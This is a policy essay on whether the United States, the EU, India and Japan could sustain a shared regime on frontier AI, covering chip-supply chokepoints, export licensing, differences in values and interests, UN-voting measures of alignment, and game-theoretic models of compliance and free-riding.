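# Can democracies with divergent values sustain a shared regime on frontier AI?

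## What would a shared regime control, and who would have to join?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Companies train these models by running an enormous number of calculations over text, code and images until the models give useful answers. Running the finished models for customers takes further calculation. The computing power for training and running models is called compute, and it comes mostly from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in building frontier models.

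In international relations, a regime is a set of shared rules and procedures that states follow over years, whether or not a treaty binds them. Governments already run such regimes for nuclear and missile exports. Whether democracies as different as the United States, the EU members, India and Japan could sustain one for frontier AI depends a good deal on what the rules would cover, because different rules require different countries to take part.

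### Denial controls and safety rules

Denial controls keep chips, chip-making equipment, computing services or models from certain countries or users. American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are the best-known case. Safety rules require developers to test, secure, report on or hold back their models, as the EU's AI Act does for the largest ones.

A state can easily want safety rules without denial controls, or the reverse. For a country with no frontier developer and a few firms that sell equipment to China, safety rules would protect citizens from foreign models at almost no cost to its industry, while denial controls would reduce those firms' sales and might bring Chinese retaliation. A US government that worries mainly about China could prefer denial controls, reasoning that keeping chips out of Chinese hands protects the US lead while testing duties slow down the firms that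 produced it.

One reason to pursue both together comes from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which argues that a tight race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety and that a clear lead over authoritarian states relieves the pressure. A lead improves safety only if the leading countries use the extra time for caution. Export controls also don't stop American developers from racing one another.

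### From chip design to trained model

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that only a few firms can perform, which lets their governments block it. AI chip production has several chokepoints.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips supplied over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small share. The US government can therefore block the chip trade at the design stage.

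Most of these companies own no chip factories. The factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Japan's Tokyo Electron is a major maker of other chip-making tools, and Japanese firms are leading suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted some equipment sales to China. They also have leverage over machines that China already owns. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of the whole supply chain by the research firm Rhodium Group, warns that advanced tools in Chinese factories would degrade and eventually fail without foreign maintenance and spare parts.

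Taiwan dominates chip fabrication. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC has one plant running in Arizona and plans five more there, but a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and customers have already booked the entire output of the fourth Arizona plant, where construction has not started. Taiwan's position therefore looks safe for some years. However, most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so they could not simply sign a treaty with it.

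The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Rhodium Group reports that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85 percent of that market and the American firm Micron holds the rest. Memory possibly deserves more attention than lithography, though it gets less. It made up about two thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls closed the market. Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

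TSMC also packages nearly all leading AI chips, joining processor and memory into one unit, and this gives Taiwan a second chokepoint. Epoch AI found that four American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

The finished chips go into data centres, where developers use them to train models. A trained model is software that a company can copy or offer over the internet, and the US government can also restrict access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the developer Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, including foreigners living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic shut the models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The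 department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. The stated worry was a way around safeguards against misuse in hacking, so the department was using an export control, which is designed to deny foreigners access to technology, to address a safety problem.

A denial regime therefore needs five governments: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. If one stays out, China can buy from it at that step of the supply chain. They would join knowing that China has chokepoints too. Rhodium Group counts China as the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. In October 2025 Beijing announced that magnets made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if they contained as little as 0.1 percent of certain Chinese rare earths. It then postponed the rule for a year as part of a truce with Washington.

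Safety rules have different indispensable members because they depend on authority over the companies that build frontier models. Those members are the United States and, after it, China, the main target of the denial controls. A Dutch or Korean refusal would hurt a safety regime much less.

### Where the compute sits

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China 14 percent and the EU less than 5 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports almost the same split, 75 percent to 15, with Britain, Germany and Japan in marginal roles. An October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, which starts from customs records, finds that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The American share varies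 little with the method, but China's is less certain, partly because customs records miss smuggled chips.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. A government that hosts an American-owned data centre can tax it, inspect it and require certain data to stay in the country. But as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, this does not give it control over the models trained there, and the chips and software updates still come from abroad.

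A country can control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain without having much computing power itself. South Korea could cut off most of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, yet it has no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The large AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

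### What India and the EU bring

India cannot block any step in this chain. ASML is in the EU, but member states issue export licences under a common EU regulation, so the Dutch government, rather than the EU, decides whether a given machine can be exported.

India and Europe offer size. Each is a very large market for AI services, and India trains many of the engineers who design chips and write software for companies elsewhere. Indian data-centre projects announced since 2025 would total nearly 20 gigawatts if all were built, according to Rhodium Group. India also generated about 1,900 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against some 800 for all the Gulf states, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a coalition of democracies that included India would generate considerably more power than China. European companies and funds have capital to invest. India and Europe can also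 use law. Their privacy and data rules oblige firms to run some work locally, and because their markets are large, their governments can require firms to meet safety conditions before selling there.

These assets are valuable, but other countries can offer substitutes for most of them. The Carnegie paper compares the value of the same hypothetical data centre in ten countries, and India comes fifth. If Indian projects went a year faster, India would come second, and if American ones went a year slower, the United States would drop to fifth. Companies can therefore choose among countries when they site a data centre, but not when they buy an extreme ultraviolet machine. The paper argues that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country leverage like that of oil exporters, provided it could credibly threaten to take the supply offline. Carrying out the threat would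 mean switching off data centres in which the country's own economy had a stake, so it seems more useful in a crisis than in ordinary bargaining.

A more defensive reason to include India in a denial regime is to prevent evasion. A country with many data centres that are not covered by shared rules could rent compute to firms that the members refuse to supply.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. Governments keep lists of controlled items, many of them dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Whether an item needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will use it. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the United States may refuse an adversary something it lets an ally have.

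In the American system, a company applies for an export license to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 750* sets out the procedure. Within nine days of registering an application, the bureau must approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, send it back, or pass it to other departments, typically Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that gives no reasoned answer in time counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a department that still objects can appeal through two higher bodies to the President. The limit for the whole process is 90 days, but some steps don't count toward it, including checks on the buyer and any consultation with other governments that an international regime requires.

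A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties named in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Officials may visit the buyer before or after shipment. Greenberg Traurig notes that advanced chips need a licence if the recipient's parent company is headquartered in China, even when the chips are going to a third country.

Much of the policy is in the standing instructions on how officials should treat a class of licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from that presumption to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the new policy caps the total processing power exported at half of what goes to American customers and requires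 applicants to describe how the buyer will screen its remote users. The chips needed a licence both before and after the change, so partners who had agreed with Washington only on a common list of controlled goods would have had no say in it.

Export controls also require staff to review license applications. GAO found that the part of BIS that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while controls on Russia and China added to its work.

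### Agreement, compliance and results

People debating a shared regime often conflate three questions: whether partners can agree on rules, whether they will comply, and whether the rules will achieve their purpose. Even if the answer to one is yes, the others remain largely open.

Agreement is the easiest to observe, because governments publish what they sign. It is also easy to reach when the terms require little. A long membership list, such as that of the American-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, is so far evidence only that the members agree on its text.

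Compliance is harder to see. A state defects when it breaks a shared rule it has accepted, whether openly or through lax enforcement. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. But smugglers are private parties, and their success does not prove that any government defected. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. The trade figures do not show what Malaysian officials knew. Chinese firms have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal as of spring 2026. Where it was legal, it reflected a gap in the rules rather than a failure to comply.

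Chip controls look fairly successful if their purpose was to limit how much compute China has, but much less so if it was to keep Chinese models far behind. American AI firms spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023, and Rhodium Group credits the controls with part of that lead. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap in model capabilities through better algorithms, smuggled and rented chips, and training on the outputs of American models.

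Full compliance might even work against the aim in the long run. Since mid-2024, the sales of the five leading foreign toolmakers in China have shrunk by about 3 percent a year, while the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 percent. Beijing was already pushing for self-sufficiency, so the controls cannot account for the whole shift. Safety rules have a similar weakness when developers publish their models for anyone to download, as leading Chinese developers often do. Every member could fully enforce its testing duties while companies on its territory ran a model that no member had tested.

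## Where do the United States, the EU, India and Japan disagree?

Governments want shared AI rules for different reasons. Their disagreements come from differences in values (what AI should be for and which rights should limit it), interests (who pays for a rule and who profits) and threat perception (how dangerous they judge China, or AI itself, to be). Most disputes mix these, but each source calls for a different remedy, so it helps to know which one dominates.

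### Three sources of disagreement

The United States and the EU hold different values on discrimination. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which the White House lists on its *AI Action Plan* page. His administration regards many attempts to correct racial or sexual bias in models as ideology that distorts their answers. EU law treats protection from discrimination as a fundamental right. Neither money nor better intelligence about China would settle this disagreement. The practical remedy is to leave bias out of the shared regime and let each side write its own law on it. Partners could still agree to test models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

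A dispute over the Dutch firm ASML is mainly about interests. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, report that the Dutch government applied strict controls to ASML while Washington regularly licensed exports by some American toolmakers. Some European policymakers suspected that the controls were meant to help American firms. US officials could reply that China's share of ASML's revenue kept rising. The two governments could hold identical views of China and still quarrel over whose companies lose the sales. Equal licensing or compensation would help.

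Calcara and Meyers find that Washington is far more willing than the EU to describe China as a threat, and that EU members disagree among themselves. They suggest joint risk assessment and scenario planning to narrow the gap. Europe's response to Russia suggests that a change in perceived threat can help align policy. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU and the United States drew up a common list of high-priority goods to withhold from Russia and aligned their sanctions on particular companies, although their values had not moved closer. It probably helped that Russia was a much smaller market than China, so restricting trade with it cost less.

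### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, sets the goal of "global dominance" in AI. It aims to achieve this through less regulation, more data centres and electricity, and exports of American chips and models to allies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a passage on using policy levers to "induce key allies to adopt" matching protections and export controls. Under the plan, allies would buy American AI and mostly follow American controls rather than help write them.

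Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued partly from values, saying that people should govern AI locally and that centralised control in the name of safety could become tyrannical (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). His position also fits American commercial interests, since by his count more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

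Kratsios dismissed a focus on "speculative risks", but by June the administration had become noticeably more worried about AI itself. A presidential order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review was voluntary, and officials gained no power to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Yet that same month the Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign access to two Anthropic models, and by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

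The United States has few standing rules on AI but intervenes case by case, so "light regulation" only half describes its policy. Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not published it. Foreign governments would find it hard to align their rules with an unpublished framework. Later in September, the vice president presented an accord with industry as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

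The American position is also divided. Calcara and Meyers see disagreement inside the administration about how to treat China, with export controls used at different times for national security, industrial policy and trade bargaining. The federal government and the states disagree too. The White House's list of AI measures includes a December 2025 order against state AI laws, some of which, including California's, regulate frontier developers.

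### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter (Article 1). It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places duties on the developers of large models. The Act leaves military and national security uses to member states, so the EU has a shared law on AI safety but no equivalent policy on denial.

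The EU is firmer about who may change that law than about the detail of any duty in it. In July 2026 it was preparing a technology dialogue with Washington and wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the US government had just released from export controls. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, nevertheless said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Yet the Commission had itself proposed in 2025 to delay most of the rules on deploying AI.

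Europeans also want "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American technology. But Calcara and Meyers point out that the "gigafactories" the Commission supports, large computing centres for European developers, will probably run on US-designed chips. Some economists and European technology firms prefer to build on foreign AI and lead in a few sectors.

France and the Netherlands illustrate the split among EU members. France has a developer of large models, Mistral, and has long kept its distance from American leadership. It objected to Pax Silica. The Netherlands has ASML to protect and has usually been closer to Washington on security. After American pressure, it intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. But it too hesitated over an American-led Pax Silica that bypassed the EU. The two countries seem to disagree less about whether Europe should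 be independent than about how much to give up for it. Some member states also insist that the Commission has "no role to play" in export controls, which makes it hard for the EU to bargain as a bloc even when its members want similar things.

### India

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. The ministry decided against a separate AI law for now and relied on existing statutes, with a governance group and a safety institute to advise. The guidelines also treat access to computing power and data as part of governance, which a European regulator would more likely regard as industrial policy. India has few frontier developers and hundreds of millions of poor people, so a major risk for it is that AI's benefits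 go elsewhere.

India is closer to the United States than to the EU on this point, but it does not want to depend on either. For decades, Indian foreign policy has sought strategic autonomy, which means keeping the country's main choices free from any one partner's pressure. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN lists development in the Global South among its priorities for the UN session beginning in 2026 and describes India as a "bridge builder". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as showing India's ambition to counterbalance the United States and China.

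India is wary of China. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. India may see China as a greater military danger than most European governments do, yet still refuse to join a bloc against it. Briefings on the Chinese threat would do little to change that. Guaranteed access to chips might do more, since India remembers the Biden administration's export plan, which put it in what Kratsios called a "supposed second tier".

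Indians disagree about how much AI the country must build itself to be autonomous. The government's IndiaAI Mission pays domestic companies such as Sarvam to train large models, while the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani has argued that India should build applications and leave such models to Silicon Valley. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found support in New Delhi for concentrating on public services and India's 22 official languages instead of developing a wholly independent set of technologies.

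### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mostly promotes AI rather than restricting it. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but the Act contains no fines. Japanese ministers have spoken of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. A company could comply with the Act without changing much, which leaves Japan free to work with both the United States and the EU on safety.

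Japan has China and North Korea as neighbours, and it depends for its security on a treaty with the United States and on American forces based in Japan. An American request about chips therefore carries more weight in Tokyo than in New Delhi. But Japanese makers of chipmaking tools earn much of their revenue in China, so the government has to weigh the alliance against the interests of some of the country's most successful companies. Japanese newspapers and artists also complain that the country's copyright law gives AI developers too much freedom to train on their work.

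American allies can quarrel with each other. In 2019, during a wider dispute with South Korea, Japan tightened its controls on chip materials going there. A denial regime would need both governments. Calcara and Meyers cite research showing that Japanese exporters suffered delayed approvals and lower demand as a result.

### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The signatories included France, India, Japan, the EU and China. The United States and Britain refused, for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris of "excessive regulation", the German broadcaster DW (2025)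 reported. Britain might have signed a tougher text, but the United States would have objected to it more strongly.

A year later the United States did sign the New Delhi Declaration, alongside the EU, Britain, China, Iran and Russia, according to MeriTalk. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations as initial endorsers, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that three more countries soon joined. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands among the endorsers and puts attendance at about 118 countries, so some thirty seem to have attended without initially endorsing the declaration.

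American views had not changed much in the meantime. That same week, Kratsios had listed "equity" among the ideological obsessions that he said serve as excuses for bureaucracy. The declaration's signatories agreed that the world should share AI's benefits equitably, according to a summary in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. But Washington could sign without giving anything up, because the text also affirmed respect for national sovereignty and, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), was nonbinding.

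"Sovereignty" was a convenient word because the parties mean different things by it. For Kratsios it means owning and using the best available technology, which he expects to be largely American. In India it often means services in Indian languages under Indian control. For the EU it means relying less on American suppliers. Members of a denial regime would have to choose among these meanings the first time one of them wanted to buy from a supplier the United States distrusted.

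### Measuring distance with UN votes

Political scientists often use votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate how far apart governments are. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, give each country an "ideal point" on a single line that reflects its position toward the US-led liberal order. They assume that a government votes yes, abstains or votes no depending on where it stands relative to a resolution, and estimate the positions that best explain thousands of votes. Many resolutions return unchanged each year, which helps to separate a change in a government's position from a change in the UN's agenda.

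*Fragmentation?* (Airaudo, de Soyres et al., 2025), a Federal Reserve note, converts these positions into a score. The score is a country's distance from China minus its distance from the United States, divided by the sum of the two distances. By construction, the United States scores 1 and China scores −1. The EU does not vote as a bloc, so the table below, which uses data published with the note, lists three of its members.

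| Country | 2023, all votes | 2021, all votes | 2021, economic votes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Netherlands | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Japan | 0.03 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| India | −0.69 | −0.89 | −0.86 |

India is the outlier, and a regime that includes it must bridge a larger gap in general foreign policy than one limited to treaty allies. Beyond that, the scores are a poor guide to AI policy, because General Assembly votes cover subjects such as human rights and colonialism, and very few concern chips. France votes closer to the United States than any other EU member does, yet it is among the most reluctant to follow an American lead on technology. Japan's 2023 score is about the same as those of Cyprus and Ireland, neither of which has a defence treaty with Washington.

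The results also depend on the method. Airaudo and colleagues sorted countries into a US-leaning bloc, a China-leaning bloc and a nonaligned group. Using 2023 positions instead of 2021 ones moved 48 percent of countries to a different group, and counting only economic votes moved 31 percent. The formula can also make a country look friendlier to Washington than another whose positions are closer to Washington's. If China is at 0 on the line and the United States at 10, a country at 2 scores −0.6, but a country at −5, farther from the United States than China is, scores −0.5. This probably explains why Syria's 2023 score, −0.62, is higher than India's.

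A bigger problem is that the 2023 figures predate a large shift by the United States. In February 2025 it voted with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against a General Assembly resolution condemning Russian aggression in Ukraine (NZ Herald). Japan supported the resolution (The Diplomat, *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution*, 2025), and India abstained (Telangana Today, *India abstains on series of resolutions on Ukraine amendments*, 2025). Hungary broke EU unanimity by siding with the United States (Elcano Royal Institute, *Power politics and the fear factor*).

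Erik Voeten, who maintains the voting database, found that this was part of a pattern. His *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026) counts 12 repeated resolutions on which the United States switched its vote in 2025, its highest number in any year. On such resolutions, 104 countries, including the main American allies, did not change their votes. A lower score for Japan or Germany after 2024 could therefore reflect only a change in how the United States voted. For a shared regime, this means the leading member's position is currently harder to predict than its partners'.

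### Do shared rules need shared values?

Some people argue that governments this far apart cannot keep common rules, because each will interpret them according to its own values. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls considered a similar problem within a single country, asking how citizens with incompatible religious and moral beliefs could support the same institutions for generations. He thought they could reach an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same political principles for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. For example, a Catholic may defend religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist may defend it because no church has proved its case. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile.

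A rule that developers must test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks could plausibly attract an overlapping consensus, with each party supporting it for its own reasons. The EU can support it as protection for citizens, the United States as national security, India as a condition of spreading AI safely to people who have never used it, and Japan as a way to earn public trust without heavy regulation.

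Denying chips to China is harder to fit into this scheme. Washington has a reason to do it because it seeks dominance, and Tokyo has one because it wants to protect its own security. India fears China but also believes rich countries should not ration technology, so it would more likely join in exchange for chips. Rawls would call this a modus vivendi, and it would weaken if India found another supplier. It could still be worth having. Rawls thought religious toleration in Europe began as a truce between exhausted enemies, and people came to value it for itself only later.

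Rawls's theory is hard to apply to states because it concerns citizens who share a constitution and courts and expect to live together permanently. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) extends the theory to relations between peoples, but its principles, such as keeping treaties and respecting independence, are too general to help decide how powerful a chip may be before it needs a licence.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about the foundations of law often agree on the result of a particular case. They give a modest reason and leave the deeper dispute alone, which saves time and lets everyone keep their fundamental beliefs. Governments can agree on a control list in the same way. Customs officers in two countries will stop the same machine even if one government listed it because it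 fears the Chinese army and the other because it fears American tariffs.

Sunstein also described the reverse situation, in which people agree on an abstraction such as equality but disagree about what it requires. The New Delhi Declaration is much closer to this, because its signatories agree on the wording but would disagree about particular cases. A working regime needs governments to agree on cases, even if they would never sign the same statement of principles. Summit declarations and quarrels about values at summits are therefore both weak evidence about whether a regime can work.

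### When a new case arises

An agreement that doesn't state its purpose can work until something happens that the drafters did not foresee. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee. The H200 has about six times the processing performance of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The sale undermines export controls if their purpose is to keep computing power from the Chinese military, but serves them if the purpose is to keep China dependent on American chips or to raise revenue for Washington. A partner that had joined for the military reason could not have objected without an agreed purpose to cite.

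Unstated reasons also invite suspicion, because governments represent companies that compete for customers, which judges on the same court rarely do. European officials who received no convincing explanation of why American toolmakers got licences could easily assume the reason was commercial.

An ally might have agreed both that governments should secure dangerous models and that trusted partners should have access to the best ones, without seeing any harm in either commitment. They conflicted in June 2026, when foreign access to Anthropic's models was temporarily banned, and the US government alone decided which came first. A government that loses an argument about export controls can go on selling, whereas a court can settle such a dispute by majority vote and bind the judges who lose.

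## What makes cooperation hold when each state could gain by breaking it?

No international court can make a government refuse a sale to China or punish it for approving one, so states would have to enforce shared rules on frontier AI themselves. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models the same difficulty for treaties on shared natural resources. An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond if it cheated or left. Barrett found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Chip controls have an advantage because only five governments have to take part, though most of them have a great deal to sell.

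### Who can undo whose restraint

High-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea and the United States. If Washington stopped Micron from selling it to China while Seoul let SK Hynix and Samsung continue, the Korean firms would take Micron's orders. Selling a restricted customer what another country's firms have been told not to sell is called backfilling. China would still get its memory, and the United States would lose sales for almost no gain in security. Each government would like the other to hold back while its own firms sell, and each fears being the only one to hold back. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. How fast the control fails depends on the other suppliers' spare capacity. If Seoul restricted sales and Washington did not, Micron's market share would be too small for it to replace the Korean firms quickly.

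The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A Dutch refusal to export them therefore works whatever other governments do, and the Dutch need not worry about being undercut. They still bear the cost, because ASML loses the sales while the United States and Japan gain security without giving up any revenue from such machines.

Free-riding does less damage to safety research than to chip controls. If a British institute publishes a test that detects whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, India can use it without leaving Britain worse off. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that governments should treat the means of checking AI systems' work as a public good. A country that contributes nothing to such research doesn't destroy it, whereas a country that sells the chips its partners withhold destroys the control.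 Partners will probably fund too little of the research, though. Safety rules are more vulnerable than safety research, because a lenient member could attract developers who want to avoid testing duties elsewhere.

### Why small allies pay less

In the best-known account of free-riding among allies, *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser try to explain why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its European allies, who were much closer to the Soviet army. They treat deterrence as a public good. Each ally buys defence until another unit costs more than it is worth to that ally, ignoring its value to the others. The alliance therefore buys too little in total, and the ally that values defence most buys a disproportionate share.

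A large country might buy 30 units of defence on its own, and a small one 10. In the simplest version of the model, once they are allies, the large country supplies all 30 and the small one supplies none because it already has more protection than it would have bought. In practice, the small ally usually buys some defence, since free protection leaves it with more money to spend.

Defence spending by 14 NATO members in 1964 fits the theory moderately well. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The American budget also paid for commitments outside Europe,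 so these figures overstate how unevenly the alliance shared its burden.

In this theory a "large" ally is one that puts a high value on the shared good, whether because it is rich, exposed to the enemy or ideologically committed. If the United States worried about China more than its partners did, it would end up paying for most of the work of tracking smuggled chips, even if the partners were equally rich. The theory fits chip controls themselves less well, because their costs depend on where the affected companies are. The Netherlands can therefore give up more in sales than much larger countries such as India, which has almost no such sales to lose.

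Olson and Zeckhauser thought appeals to fairness would fail because small allies were acting in their own interest. They preferred that each member pay a fixed percentage of the cost of every additional unit. NATO already financed shared pipelines and supply depots this way, and smaller members paid a larger proportion of their incomes for them than big members did. It probably helped that the continental members kept the facilities. AI partners could use fixed shares to fund joint testing or to compensate a toolmaker for lost orders.

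### A game with a future

Governments decide on chip exports year after year, so a government tempted to break a rule today has to consider how its partners will respond next year. A simple repeated game shows when the expected response is enough to deter it.

In every round, a partner that restricts its exports gains security worth *b* and loses sales worth *c*. If it breaks the rule, it gets *g* in that round, which includes the extra sales and any security it still gets from the others' restraint. Its partners then abandon the regime, and everyone gets 0 from then on. The government values a benefit in the next round at δ (delta) times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. This weight reflects impatience and the chance that the regime will end for an unrelated reason.

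A partner that always complies receives *b* − *c* now, δ(*b* − *c*) next round, δ²(*b* − *c*) after that, and so on. The series adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ). Breaking the rule brings *g* and nothing afterwards. Compliance is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − (*b* − *c*)/*g*.

Suppose a state gives up 3 in each round it complies (*c*) and gains 8 once if it breaks the agreement (*g*). A partner that gets a benefit of 5 per round from cooperation (*b*) complies if δ, the weight it puts on the next round relative to the current one, is at least 0.75. A partner that cares less about the threat, with *b* = 3.5, complies only if δ is at least about 0.94. If *b* is below *c*, the partner loses by complying in every round, so it won't comply without help, however patient it is.

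A government that discounts the future by about 5 percent a year has a δ of 0.95, which is just enough to keep the second partner complying. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that the regime will collapse for other reasons, δ falls to 0.93 and that partner sells. The partner with *b* = 5 would keep complying until that chance reached about 21 percent. A small risk of collapse can therefore be enough to lose a partner that was only just willing to join. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the security value of a chip control in the same units as lost sales with much confidence.

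In the game, partners notice a breach immediately. If a government can instead hide its sales for two rounds and earn *g* in both, the threshold for the first partner rises from 0.75 to 0.87, and with four hidden rounds it rises to 0.93. Detection is also uncertain, because smuggled chips don't prove that a government defected. Partners who punish on suspicion may destroy the regime over a private crime, but waiting for proof lets governments benefit from lax enforcement.

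The game also treats each country as a single person, which leaves out firms and domestic politics. A few companies bear most of the lost sales and have a strong reason to lobby, while the security benefit is spread over the whole population. Ministers may therefore act as if *c* were larger than it is. A government facing an election might take *g* now and leave the consequences to its successor. Politics can also help cooperation hold, as when a legislature hostile to China would punish ministers for approving a sale.

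Finally, the payoffs in the game never change, but in reality they probably will. As Chinese suppliers improve, denying China foreign equipment achieves less, so *b* falls. A partner that expects *b* to drop below *c* in a few years has less future cooperation to lose, so it may start selling well before then.

### Which punishments are believable?

In the game, if South Korea approved one large shipment of memory to China, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan would punish it by lifting all their own controls. That threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would give China far more than the Korean sale did. Barrett makes this objection to theories that rely on severe penalties in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Punishing a cheat usually hurts the countries that do the punishing, so the larger a penalty has to be, the less credible it is.

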